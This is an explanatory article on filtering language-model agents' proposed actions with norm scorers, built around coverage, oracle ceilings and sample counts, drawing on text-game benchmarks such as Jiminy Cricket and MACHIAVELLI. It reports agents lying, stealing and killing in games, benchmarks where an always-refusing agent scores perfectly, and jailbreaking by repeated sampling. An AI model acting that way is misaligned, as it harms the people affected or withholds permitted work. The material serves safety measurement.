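# When a language model rarely proposes acceptable actions: the limits of reranking by norms

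## How an agent generates and reranks actions

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. If the text describes a situation and a goal, the continuation can describe the next action, and other software can carry it out. A system that works this way is a language-model agent. Companies use such agents to edit code, run commands and update customer records, and researchers have had them play text adventure games.

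An agent can reach its goal by means that most people would object to. One safeguard is to use two models to choose its actions. A *generator* writes several possible actions, and a *norm scorer* rates how well each one fits social or moral norms. The agent then carries out the action with the highest rating. Researchers call this *reranking*, or *best-of-N*, where N is the number of actions the generator writes. It doesn't require retraining the generator, and recognising a decent action is generally easier than coming up with one. But the norm scorer can choose only among the actions the generator wrote, so if all of them are bad, even a flawless scorer will pick a bad one.

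### From situation to action

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 short narratives collected from crowdworkers. Each has a norm, a situation, an intention and two actions that fulfil the intention, one that follows the norm and one that violates it. In one narrative, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his energetic border collie so that she is calm at home. In the crowdworker's moral version, he walks her on a leash for a full hour.

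A reranking agent starts from the same material. The norm, the situation and the intention go into the generator as text, and this text is the *context*. The generator writes an action one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches an end marker. This random picking is *sampling*. In notation close to that of *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), a study of agents in text games, an action a is a sequence of tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Its probability in situation s is the product of the steps:

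G(a | s) = G(a₁ | s) × G(a₂ | s, a₁) × G(a₃ | s, a₁, a₂) × …

A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. So if the word "leash" is improbable where it would have to appear, that wording of the action is at least as improbable, however natural the rest of the sentence is.

Because sampling is random, the same context can yield different actions on different draws. The generator draws N actions, called *candidates*. *Temperature* flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each token is picked, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. *Truncation* sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, p. Emelin and colleagues drew ten candidates per story using top-p truncation with p set to 0.9.

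The norm scorer then rates the candidates. In *Moral Stories*, the scorer is a classifier that takes the norm, the situation, the intention and one candidate action, and outputs the probability that the action is moral. The program sorts the ten candidates by this probability and returns the top one.

That experiment stops after one action, because a story needs only one. An agent executes the top-ranked action, observes the result, adds both to the context and begins again. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this loop in 25 text adventure games. GPT-2, an early language model, proposed commands, and a classifier rated each one for immorality. The agent also had a learned estimate, Q, of how much game reward each command would eventually bring. When a command's immorality score passed a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 from its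 Q, which was enough to ban the command in practice. But if every candidate is over the threshold, they all lose the same 10 points, their order doesn't change, and the agent chooses as it would without the classifier.

The loop looks much the same in current agents, though its components are larger. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a generator proposed four or eight commands at each turn of a computing task, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. A second language model read the whole list and picked the command most likely to make progress. The criterion was usefulness rather than norms, but the procedure is the same. Only the chosen command ran, which matters even more when the criterion is a norm, because a harmful candidate does no harm if the agent never executes it. Choosing before execution also suits agents on a user's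 own computer, where nobody can run eight copies of the machine to compare the results. The method multiplied the number of output tokens per attempt by between 3.6 and 8.7.

The weaker of the two generators solved 47.5% of attempts alone and 55.2% when it proposed eight candidates per turn for stronger models to choose from. Those stronger models scored above 80% on the same tasks in public evaluations, which used somewhat different surrounding software. Having them choose therefore closed only a modest part of the gap. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the generator's abilities limit the gains, although pass rates alone cannot show how often the list lacked a good command and how often the choosing model overlooked one.

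### What counts as acceptable

An *acceptable action* respects the norm, serves the agent's goal, and is something the agent can carry out. The first two conditions match the definition of a moral action in *Moral Stories*. The third hardly matters in a written story, but it matters a lot when an agent has to carry out the action the text describes.

The *proposal rate*, p, is the probability that a single draw from the generator is an acceptable action. It is the sum of G(a | s) over every acceptable action a, so every way of writing "walk the dog for an hour on her leash" counts towards it. (This p is unrelated to the p in top-p.) The proposal rate depends on the generator, the situation, the prompt and the sampling settings. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is acceptable.

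Coverage describes the candidates that the generator proposes, and the agent's choice among them depends on the scorer. One useful measure of a scorer is its *false-pass rate*, the share of unacceptable actions that it approves. Researchers sometimes substitute an *oracle scorer*, which uses the true labels, to find the best result that selection alone could reach. An agent may also use *revision*, rewriting a rejected candidate instead of drawing a new one.

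The definition of an acceptable action has to include the goal, because doing nothing breaks very few norms. If James keeps the dog indoors all day, he has not let her off the leash, but she is still full of energy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a generator's draws have the dog running loose, 38% keep her at home and 2% are long walks on a leash. Ten independent draws will include an action that respects the norm about 99% of the time, but an acceptable one only about 18% of the time. Someone who measured only the first figure would conclude that the generator was fine and blame the scorer for any remaining failures.

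Evaluations of real agents show how wide the gap between obeying rules and completing a task can be. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents on customer-service work such as refunds and account changes. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents broke none of them in 91.2% of trials but met all the task's requirements in only 66.8%. Roughly a quarter of the trials that broke no prohibition therefore still fell short of the requirements. In an earlier benchmark, *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), the average completion rate for three web agents fell from 24.3% to 15.0% when only tasks completed without breaking any policy were counted. These figures describe whole tasks rather than single candidate actions, but a candidate can also obey every rule and still not do what the task requires.

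*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 60% of the core benchmarks it reviewed measure only unsafe behaviour, not usefulness, so they cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) notes that an agent that always refuses can get the maximum score on one of its own safety measures, so it also reports task completion.

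### Four ways to end up with a bad action

For James, the reranker in *Moral Stories* chose a short daily walk from ten candidate actions. This action misses the norm because it mentions no leash, and it misses the intention because a short walk will not tire out a border collie. The published figure omits the other nine candidates, so it is unclear whether none of them was a long walk on a leash, or whether one was and the classifier preferred the short walk.

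Elsewhere in the figure, the same generator without reranking wrote that James takes the dog on long walks with him, again without a leash. But when instructed to write the *immoral* action, it wrote that James puts the dog on a "leech" and forces her to go on long walks. So the generator could produce a leashed walk, at least under that other instruction. This evidence makes a low proposal rate plausible but doesn't establish it, and a scoring error remains possible.

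A missing candidate and a scoring error are two of four distinct ways in which reranking can fail. The table applies each to James.

| What went wrong | How it would look for James | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptable action exists | Every way of tiring the dog breaks the norm | Look for a solution outside the agent, for instance from a person |
| One exists, but the generator does not propose it | None of the ten candidates is a long walk on a leash | Label all ten candidates |
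| The generator proposes it, but the scorer rates it too low | A long leashed walk is on the list and the short walk outscores it | Compare the labels with the scores |
| The agent chooses an action it cannot carry out | The long leashed walk wins, but James owns no leash | Test the action against the actual situation |

The crowdworker's answer rules out the first row for James, but that row can be the real explanation in other cases. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses text games that supply a fixed list of actions at each scene, so the agent does not rely on a generator. Often the list's alternative to a serious wrong is a milder one, such as deceiving a character instead of killing him. If every action on the list is wrong, a scorer cannot select an acceptable one.

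Agents are poor at noticing when no valid plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on 50 planning tasks. Each task had a formal description, hidden from the models, that determined whether a valid plan existed. Ten tasks had no valid plan, and the systems recognised this in under 10% of episodes. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was well behind the best of 2026, so newer ones may do better. Still, if a generator keeps producing confident candidates, that is not evidence that an acceptable one exists.

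The opposite mistake is to conclude that a situation is hopeless because an agent failed in it. To guard against this when testing coding agents, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, specify before each test whether the agent could finish the task safely with the permissions, information and resources it has. If an agent does no harm but leaves the task unfinished, the outcome is "incomplete" when a safe route existed and "stopped" when none did, even if the agent behaved identically in both cases. When every agent caused harm on a task, they checked whether the safe route took disproportionate effort rather than assuming that there was none.

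An action can fail in execution even when nothing in its text suggests that it will. Impossible actions are not acceptable by the definition above, so strictly the scorer is wrong to pass one. But a norm scorer that is given only a sentence about a leash cannot check the hook by James's door. In planning, an action is *applicable* if the current state of the world meets its preconditions. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had agents act step by step, with any inapplicable action ending the episode, violated preconditions ended most of the failed episodes. The best step-by-step agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, against 78% for the best system that wrote out a whole plan in advance. The agents mostly acted without first inspecting the state.

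Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, found the same kind of error in a simulated kitchen, where models planned to pick something up with their hands already full. Depending on the model, between 66% and 99% of plans contained at least one step that the simulator could not execute. The plans were around 27 actions long and contained an average of about two to five impossible steps, so most individual actions were executable. *SIMMER* also has a harder case, in which every step works but causes harm later, such as when a cook slices raw chicken on a board and then uses the unwashed board for salad. Slicing vegetables seems harmless unless you know what was on the board before, so whoever labels candidates as acceptable needs the history as well as the text.

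In the remaining case, an acceptable action exists but the generator does not propose it. This is the hardest of the four cases to detect from outside. If a log records only the executed action, you cannot tell this case from a scoring error, as the border collie example shows. Saving and labelling all N candidates resolves that ambiguity, but it does not show whether an acceptable action existed outside the list. Hendrycks and colleagues gave their game-playing agent true moral labels and attributed the few immoral acts that remained to situations the agent "cannot avoid". The game may have offered no acceptable move in those situations, or GPT-2 may never have suggested the one that was there. Telling these apart requires a source of actions other than the generator, such as the human-written ways out of two-option moral dilemmas in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*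 (2026). If no acceptable move exists, more candidates will not help, and the agent has to stop or settle for the least bad option. If one exists but the generator seldom writes it, a different prompt, a different sampling method or more draws might add it to the list.

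## What a perfect norm scorer could achieve

Drawing more candidates or writing new prompts takes time and money, which are wasted if the list already contains good actions that the scorer fails to select. So before changing the generator, it helps to know how much of the failure it causes. The usual test is to replace the norm scorer with an oracle, which chooses by the true labels, and see how much failure remains.

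### Compliance as a product

An agent picks an acceptable action only if the generator proposes at least one and the scorer then ranks an acceptable candidate first. Call the probability of this *compliance*. It is a product of two factors:

compliance = coverage × P(scorer picks an acceptable candidate, given that the list contains one)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however the generator and the scorer are related. The equation omits the term for lists with no acceptable candidate, which is zero because the scorer has nothing acceptable to pick from them.

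*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of how AI systems turn resources into performance, calls the second factor *conditional selection accuracy* and argues for measuring it separately from coverage and from the accuracy of the system's final answer. It is conditional because the scorer's successes are divided only by the number of lists that contain an acceptable action. Dividing by the number of all lists would count the scorer as failing on lists where it had no acceptable action to choose.

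In the invented example of James, 2% of draws are long walks on a leash, and ten draws include at least one about 18% of the time. If the scorer picks such a walk in 70% of the cases where it can, compliance is about 13%. A perfect scorer would raise compliance to 18%, the most any scorer could achieve with these draws. If the generator instead proposed long leashed walks in 20% of its draws, coverage would be 89%, and the same imperfect scorer would bring compliance to about 62%.

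*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split for mathematics and science questions, where each candidate is a complete answer. It calls coverage with K candidates Pass@K, and defines the *generation-verification gap* as Pass@K minus the share of questions on which the scorer picks a correct answer. For James, the gap is about five percentage points. For an oracle, the gap is zero and the success rate equals coverage, so running an oracle isolates the first factor.

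Success rates can fall far below the ceiling. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues had various models score the same sets of answers, success rates differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points, although coverage was identical. They also note that Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, can match the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on a set of competition mathematics problems if a perfect scorer picks its answers, because the small model already writes correct answers among its wrong ones.

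Drawing more candidates raises coverage but doesn't make a good one easier to recognise. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats coverage and recognition as separate resources, because recognition requires extra information about the candidates, such as a test result, a proof checker's verdict or a trained reviewer's opinion. An agent can run its code to see whether it works, but it has no similar test for whether it has treated somebody unfairly. Recognising acceptable actions therefore depends mostly on a learned scorer, which makes a comparison with an oracle especially informative.

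However, an oracle test is only as good as its labels. An oracle whose labels covered only leash rules would accept keeping James's dog indoors. An oracle is also a diagnostic tool rather than a design for an agent, because a deployed agent has no such labels to consult.

### Oracle scores in parsing

Researchers were calculating ceilings of this kind long before language-model agents existed. A *parser* is a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure and represents it as a tree. Ratnaparkhi's 1997 paper, *A Linear Observed Time Statistical Parser Based on Maximum Entropy Models*, described a parser that could return its 20 highest-scoring trees for a sentence instead of one. He imagined a "perfect" reranking scheme that always took the best tree on the list, and noted that its performance is an upper bound for any real reranker.

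The parser's own first choices had a precision of 87%, meaning that 87% of the phrases it marked were right. Perfect reranking would have raised this to about 93%, and the share of sentences with an entirely correct tree from 30% to about 53%. This last figure, which is coverage in the strict sense, was a good reason to work on rerankers. It also meant that for nearly half the sentences no reranker could have returned the correct tree, because the tree was not among the 20.

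Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, trained a reranker and reported its score alongside the ceiling. Their parser listed the 50 most probable trees for each sentence. They measured quality with the f-score, which combines precision with recall, the share of the true phrases that the parser found. The parser's first choice scored 0.897, the reranker's 0.910 and the oracle's 0.968. So the reranker captured less than a fifth of the improvement available on the lists.

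The oracle's score also depended on the length of the list:

| Trees on the list | 1 | 2 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle f-score | 0.897 | 0.914 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

A perfect choice between two trees would have beaten the trained reranker's choice among fifty. The gains from adding trees shrank quickly, and the last 25 raised the oracle score by only 0.008. A list's length is a poor guide to its quality. Charniak and Johnson cite an earlier parser that returned about 70 trees per sentence but had an oracle score of 0.941, lower than their own parser reached with ten.

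This kind of measurement is easier in parsing than in acting. A parse tree that is mostly right earns most of the credit, but an action that is acceptable in most respects can still be a theft. An agent that chooses a bad action also has to continue from the result, whereas a bad parse of one sentence doesn't affect the next.

### GPT-2 with true moral labels

*Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games from 2021, is the closest equivalent for norms. The experiment is old and its generator is weak, but it is still useful for its design, which compares the same kind of agent with no moral filter, with a learned scorer and with true labels.

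The 10-point penalty that Hendrycks and colleagues put on flagged commands is a form of *policy shaping*, which steers an agent at the moment of choice. As a formula, it is:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × 1[f(a) > τ]

Here Q(c, a) is the agent's reward estimate for command a in context c, f(a) is the classifier's immorality score, τ is the threshold and γ is the penalty. The term in square brackets equals 1 when the score is over the threshold and 0 otherwise. The agent then picks a command at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with Q′, so a 10-point penalty effectively bans a command.

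The classifier received only the command, written as a short sentence beginning with "I", without any description of the scene. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at 0.39, where the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless commands in a test set. The oracle version replaced the classifier with the game's own labels and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

Those labels came from a team that spent six months reading the games' source code and marking every morally relevant event. Each harm has a severity from 1 to 3, with trespassing rated 1, theft 2 and murder 3. An episode lasts at most 100 actions, and its *immorality* is the total severity of the harms the agent does to others. A score of 3 could mean one murder, or a theft and a trespass.

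| Game | No filter | Classifier | Oracle | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Witness* | 1.85 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.80 |
| *Borderzone* | 2.56 | 1.38 | 0.52 | 13.20 |
| *Hitchhiker* | 3.45 | 2.61 | 0.48 | 17.80 |
| Average of all 25 | 3.13 | 1.90 | 0.13 | 14.12 |

The classifier cut average immorality from 3.13 to 1.90, a reduction of 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, but the averages in its tables do not support that figure.) With the oracle's correct labels, the average fell to 0.13. In this experiment, scorer error therefore accounted for about 93% of the immorality that got past the classifier. This is unsurprising, since the classifier answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly.

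Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the 0.13 to situations that the agent could not avoid, which is plausible given how the agent works. Its generator comes from *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020), where it lists the 30 commands it rates most probable. Many of these commands are invalid in the game. When the game rejects one, the agent in *Jiminy Cricket* tries the remaining candidate with the highest value. Because the penalty moves harmful commands to the bottom of the ranking, the agent should usually reach one only after the game has rejected every harmless command on the list. A list can therefore contain many commands that seem acceptable, none of which works.

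The immorality that remains under perfect labelling is unevenly spread across games, which the average doesn't show. The three games in the table account for about 62% of it. In *Witness*, more than half of the unfiltered immorality survived perfect labelling, so the limit on what any scorer could achieve was a bigger problem than the classifier's errors. In *Cutthroats*, the classifier raised the agent's immorality from 1.76 to 2.39, but the oracle reduced it to zero, so a perfect scorer could prevent all of it. Testing only *Cutthroats* would therefore overstate how much a better scorer could reduce harm in games like *Witness*.

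### How far the 0.13 can be trusted

Both agents made little progress. The oracle agent collected an average of 3.52% of the points still available, and the unfiltered agent 3.68%. Human expert walkthroughs, which finish the games with few unnecessary harms, had an average immorality of 14.12 across five starting points and 22.76 from the beginning of the games. In these walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent that played well would therefore have to choose between avoiding harm and making progress far more often than these agents did, and a perfect filter would sometimes leave it stuck.

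Hendrycks and colleagues also tested their agents beyond the opening scenes, starting them in each game after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the expert's walkthrough. The oracle agent's average immorality stayed below 0.3 from every starting point, but the results provide no evidence about long stretches of competent play.

The oracle's labels marked only harm, and harmless commands are easy to find in a text game, where looking around or waiting will usually do. The estimate Q was meant to account for usefulness. Completion hardly fell with the oracle in place, but the agent finished under 4% of a game, so completion had little room to fall. The 0.13 is therefore good evidence that GPT-2 nearly always proposed something harmless, but only weak evidence that it proposed something fully acceptable, meaning a harmless command as useful as the harmful one.

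The oracle is also perfect only according to its own labels, which mark an act as wrong if it has a bad side, whatever the circumstances. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* had crowdworkers judge a sample of the events in context, and they agreed with the labels on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time.

The same experiments show that correct labels are not enough unless they are used to choose the action. In one variant, Hendrycks and colleagues used the oracle's labels only in training, subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward after each immoral act and applying no penalty when it chose an action. Immorality was 1.26, almost ten times the figure for policy shaping with the same labels. Although its past actions were labelled correctly, the agent could still choose a bad one. An oracle result therefore shows the ceiling on selection only if the oracle's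 labels were used to select actions.

Subtracting one column of the table from another also gives only an approximate comparison. Each agent learned its own Q and took its own path through the games, so the classifier and the oracle chose from different lists. A stricter test would save the lists from one run and have both scorers choose from them.

### When the game writes the list

When GPT-2 proposes the actions, a better generator might have suggested an acceptable one. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels wrongs such as lying, stealing and killing, removes that possibility because its 134 text games offer a fixed menu of actions at each scene. The menu therefore determines coverage, and more sampling cannot change it.

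Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of these games. They first trained an agent purely to score points, then steered it at test time without any further training. Their version of policy shaping mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_reward(a) + α × P_norm(a)

P_reward comes from the trained agent and favours choices that earn points. P_norm comes from a classifier for one kind of violation and favours choices classified as free of it. The agent chooses by P_reward alone at α = 0 and by P_norm alone at α = 1. The oracle uses the benchmark's true labels to minimise that kind of violation. The table gives each agent's number of violations as a percentage of the number for an agent that chose at random.

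| Violation | Trained for points | Classifier alone | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-physical harm | 185 | 59 | 16 |
| Unfair treatment | 172 | 90 | 23 |
| Killing | 162 | 50 | 30 |
| Deception | 142 | 65 | 34 |
| Stealing | 134 | 71 | 43 |
| Spying | 130 | 78 | 44 |

Across the ten kinds of violation, the oracles still committed between 16% and 44% as many violations as the random agent. The simple average is about 34%, compared with 68% for the classifiers. Replacing the classifiers with perfect labels therefore removed roughly half of the remaining violations, whereas in *Jiminy Cricket* it removed nearly all of them. The two experiments measure harm differently, but a smaller reduction makes sense here because a player with a short menu often has no innocent option, while a player who can type any command nearly always has one.

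The relative importance of scorer errors and poor menus also varies by norm. The classifier for unfair treatment was the weakest of the set, with an accuracy of 67%, and the oracle avoided most of the violations that the classifier let through. A team that wanted less unfairness would therefore do better to improve the scorer first. The classifier for killing was 92.5% accurate, and about three fifths of the killings that remained under it would also have remained under the oracle, so better menus would reduce killings more than a better scorer would.

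The oracles limited harm but earned only 13.1% of the available points, barely more than the random agent's 12.0% and well below the reward-trained agent's 29.7%. Because they chose by the label alone and ignored the goal, their harm figures describe the least harm that choice-by-choice selection could do.

#### Why the figure for all violations is so high

To get the oracle's score of 82.3% in the row for all violations together, Mujtaba and colleagues ran a separate oracle for each kind of violation, counted all the violations that each one committed, and averaged the totals. No single oracle tried to avoid every kind of violation, so the score doesn't show that perfect labels hardly help.

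An oracle that aims only to avoid killing can still lie and steal. If there were ten equally common kinds of violation and the oracle cut one to 34% of the random level without changing the other nine, its total would be 93% of the random level. The reported 82.3% is somewhat lower, probably because some wrongs occur together, so that avoiding a killing often avoids physical harm too. But Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents that committed less killing and physical harm tended to commit more deception and spying, the milder wrongs that the menus often offer instead.

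The 82.3% is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent could do if it tried to follow every norm at once. The study's oracles with two targets give better evidence. An oracle told to avoid both deception and non-physical harm committed 38% of the random agent's deceptions and 30% of its non-physical harms, whereas oracles with only one of these targets committed 34% and 16%, respectively. Adding a second target worsened the result in five of the six comparisons of this kind, as one would expect if some menus have an honest option and a kind option but no option that is both. Adding a norm cannot enlarge the set of acceptable actions, so it cannot raise coverage.

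#### Walking into a bad menu

Even the single-target figures may overstate what the games force on a player, because the oracle picks the best current option without looking ahead. Suppose a character can join a gang of thieves or refuse, and nobody gets robbed in that scene. The oracle rates both options as acceptable, so it could pick either. If it joins, every option in the next chapter may be a theft. Those thefts count as unavoidable, although a player who looked ahead would have avoided them all by refusing to join.

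For an agent, then, coverage at one turn depends on the choices made at earlier turns. With a perfect scorer, the probability of getting through T turns without a violation is

coverage₁ × coverage₂ × … × coverage_T

where each term is the probability that the list at that turn has an acceptable candidate, given that the agent has behaved acceptably so far. If coverage is 99% at each of 20 turns, the agent gets through cleanly about 82% of the time. A scorer that only ever looks at the current list can't improve the later terms, except by luck.

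The count of violations has a related weakness, because it is a total for the whole playthrough and playthroughs differ in length. An agent that avoids fights may survive longer, see more menus and so collect more violations, even if it behaves better at each menu. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that shows the agent's path through the scenes and its options at each one, so users can spot loops and menus in which every option is a violation.

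The MACHIAVELLI games are fully written out, so one could in principle search their branches for a route without violations and learn how many of the remaining violations a player with foresight would have avoided. An agent working on somebody's computer has no complete set of branches to search. Labelling its saved candidate lists gives the coverage at the turns it reached, but does not show whether an earlier choice would have led to better lists.

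## How many samples a rare acceptable action takes

If an oracle test shows that the lists often lack an acceptable action, the simplest remedy is a longer list. The length needed depends on the proposal rate. For a 95% chance of including at least one acceptable action, a list needs 14 draws if one draw in five is acceptable, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

### Coverage for independent draws

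Suppose the generator writes N candidates from the same context, each without seeing the others. Every candidate has probability 1 − p of being unacceptable, so all N are unacceptable with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage is the probability that this doesn't happen:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For James, p was 0.02 and N was 10, which gives 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Solving for N gives the smallest number of draws that reaches a target coverage C:

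N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

| Proposal rate p | Draws for 50% coverage | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 14 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.02 (James) | 35 | 149 | 228 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When p is small, 95% coverage takes about 3/p draws. A list of 1/p draws contains one acceptable action on average, but some lists contain two or three and others none, so coverage is only about 63%.

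Real agents use much shorter lists than most in the table. The agents of Bhandari and colleagues proposed at most eight commands per turn. With eight candidates, p must be about 31% for coverage to reach 95%.

The formula requires the draws to be independent, but they can still be repetitive. If a generator writes nearly the same sentence ten times, the draws are still independent, because a low p for everything else already accounts for the repetition. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked independence on a public log in which a small language model attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Its success rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions, apart from sampling noise. Independence fails if the generator reads its earlier candidates, or the scorer's comments on them, before writing the next one.

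### Why the average proposal rate misleads

The table applies to a single situation, but teams usually measure p across many situations and report the average. Putting that average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose that p is 0.5 in half of an agent's situations and 0.001 in the other half. Then 100 draws cover practically all of the easy half but under 10% of the hard half, or about 55% overall. Reaching 95% overall takes 2,302 draws. If every situation had the mean rate of about 0.25, 11 draws would give 95% coverage and 100 draws would almost never fail.

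Bay and Yearick prove that applying the formula to the mean p gives an upper bound on coverage, which real coverage reaches only if every situation has the same p. Otherwise, real coverage is lower because draws beyond the first few add little in easy situations, whose high p raises the mean without improving coverage of the hard ones.

The effect is large in practice. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) had language models attempt each maths or programming problem up to 10,000 times, and counted a problem as covered if any attempt was correct. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the average success rate of a single attempt.

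| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | about 86% |
| Pythia-160M, competition maths | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | nearly 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | nearly 100% |

These models are old and weak by the standards of 2026, and the study counted correct answers rather than acceptable actions. But the gap between the last two columns comes from how much p varies across maths problems, and there is no reason to expect it to vary less across moral situations. For example, p may be lower for getting out of a promise honestly than for walking a dog without breaking a rule.

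### Why coverage rises slowly and where it stops

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 1,000 added about as much coverage as going from 10 to 100. But the formula predicts much faster growth for any one problem, because each further attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts fail by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially.

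Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the exponential decline that the formula predicts when they looked at each problem separately. The slower overall decline comes from averaging over problems. After N draws, the uncovered problems are mostly those with p below about 1/N, so the speed of the overall decline depends on how many problems have a p that close to zero.

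They showed that, for large N, the share of problems still uncovered after N draws falls in proportion to N^(−b), a *power law*, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). In the simplest case, the problems' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b = 1 and the uncovered share is 1/(N + 1). Bringing that share down to 1% takes 99 draws, whereas seven would be enough if every problem had the mean rate of 0.5.

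Under a power law with exponent b, halving the uncovered share means multiplying the number of draws by 2^(1/b), as Bay and Yearick point out. The number of draws doubles when b = 1, quadruples when b = 0.5, and grows sixteenfold when b = 0.25. In the last case, an agent that already draws 100 candidates would need 1,600.

Some sets of problems lack this tail of very hard cases. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied *jailbreaking*, in which an attacker tries many variants of a harmful request until a model complies. For most models the attacker's success rate followed a power law, but it rose faster for Llama 3 8B because every harmful request in the test eventually worked on that model. The jailbreaking data also show a safety risk of repeated sampling. Drawing many samples produces rare bad outputs as well as rare good ones, and each bad one is another chance for a norm scorer to make a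 mistake.

If p is exactly zero in some share π₀ of situations, coverage levels off at 1 − π₀ as the agent draws more candidates. Brown and colleagues saw something similar when they tested the Pythia models, a family of small language models, on programming contest problems. None of the eight models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because little of their training data was code.

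Given enough samples, a generator that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write any possible action. The rate of acceptable actions is then exactly zero only if none exists or the sampling settings rule out the necessary words. In practice, a rate of one in a billion looks the same as zero, so a plateau in coverage doesn't prove that the remaining situations are real dilemmas, where no acceptable action exists.

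### Fifty decisions in a row

Coverage multiplies across steps, so an agent with 98% coverage per step has an acceptable option at all of 50 steps only 36% of the time (0.98^50).

If p is the same at every step, moderately longer lists solve this. At p = 0.05, 77 draws per step give 98% coverage, which means a 36% chance of having an acceptable option at all 50 steps. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 99.9% coverage at each step, which takes 135 draws, a little less than twice as many.

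Variation between steps is a more serious problem. Suppose one of the 50 steps has p = 0.001 and the rest still have 0.05. With 135 draws per step, coverage at the hard step is about 13%, and the chance of having an acceptable option at every step falls from 95% to about 12%. The longer an agent works, the more likely it is to meet such a step, and a list length tuned on typical steps will be far too short for it.

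### Measuring coverage from saved candidates

All these calculations require a value for p, which a team has to estimate by labelling candidates. When acceptable actions are rare, the labelled sample may contain none, and the team can easily underestimate p as a result. A generator with p = 0.02 will produce 100 unacceptable candidates in a row about 13% of the time.

After N failures, the largest p that is still plausible is about 3/N. This comes from setting the probability of N failures, (1 − p)^N, equal to 5% and solving for p. So p could still be as high as 3% after 100 failures and 0.03% after 10,000, and no number of failures shows that it is zero.

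A second check is whether sampling still turns up anything new. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next draw will be new is the number of distinct items seen exactly once, divided by the total number of draws. Suppose that 100 candidates for James fall into six kinds of action, none acceptable, and only one kind appeared just once. The chance that the next draw is a new kind is then about 1%. Any acceptable action would be a new kind, so p is probably no higher than about 1% either. But the estimate depends on how one groups the candidates. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies it to text from language models, found that the same samples could look exhausted or far from exhausted depending on how finely it distinguished the items. Grouping by wording would make almost every candidate new, so for an agent it makes more sense to group by what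 the action does.

If some candidates are acceptable, the next quantity to estimate is pass@k, the coverage of a list of k candidates. The obvious method is to divide the number of acceptable candidates by the number of draws and put the result into the formula. On average this gives too low an answer, for the same mathematical reason that using the mean p gives too high an answer. Brown and colleagues use a standard estimator that avoids this bias. If a team has n labelled candidates for a situation, of which c are acceptable, then

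pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible lists of k that contain no acceptable candidate. If 2 of James's 100 candidates are long walks on a leash, the estimate for a list of ten is 19.1%, compared with 18.3% from the obvious method. With several situations, the team should calculate pass@k for each one and then average the results, since averaging p first would bring back the error described above.

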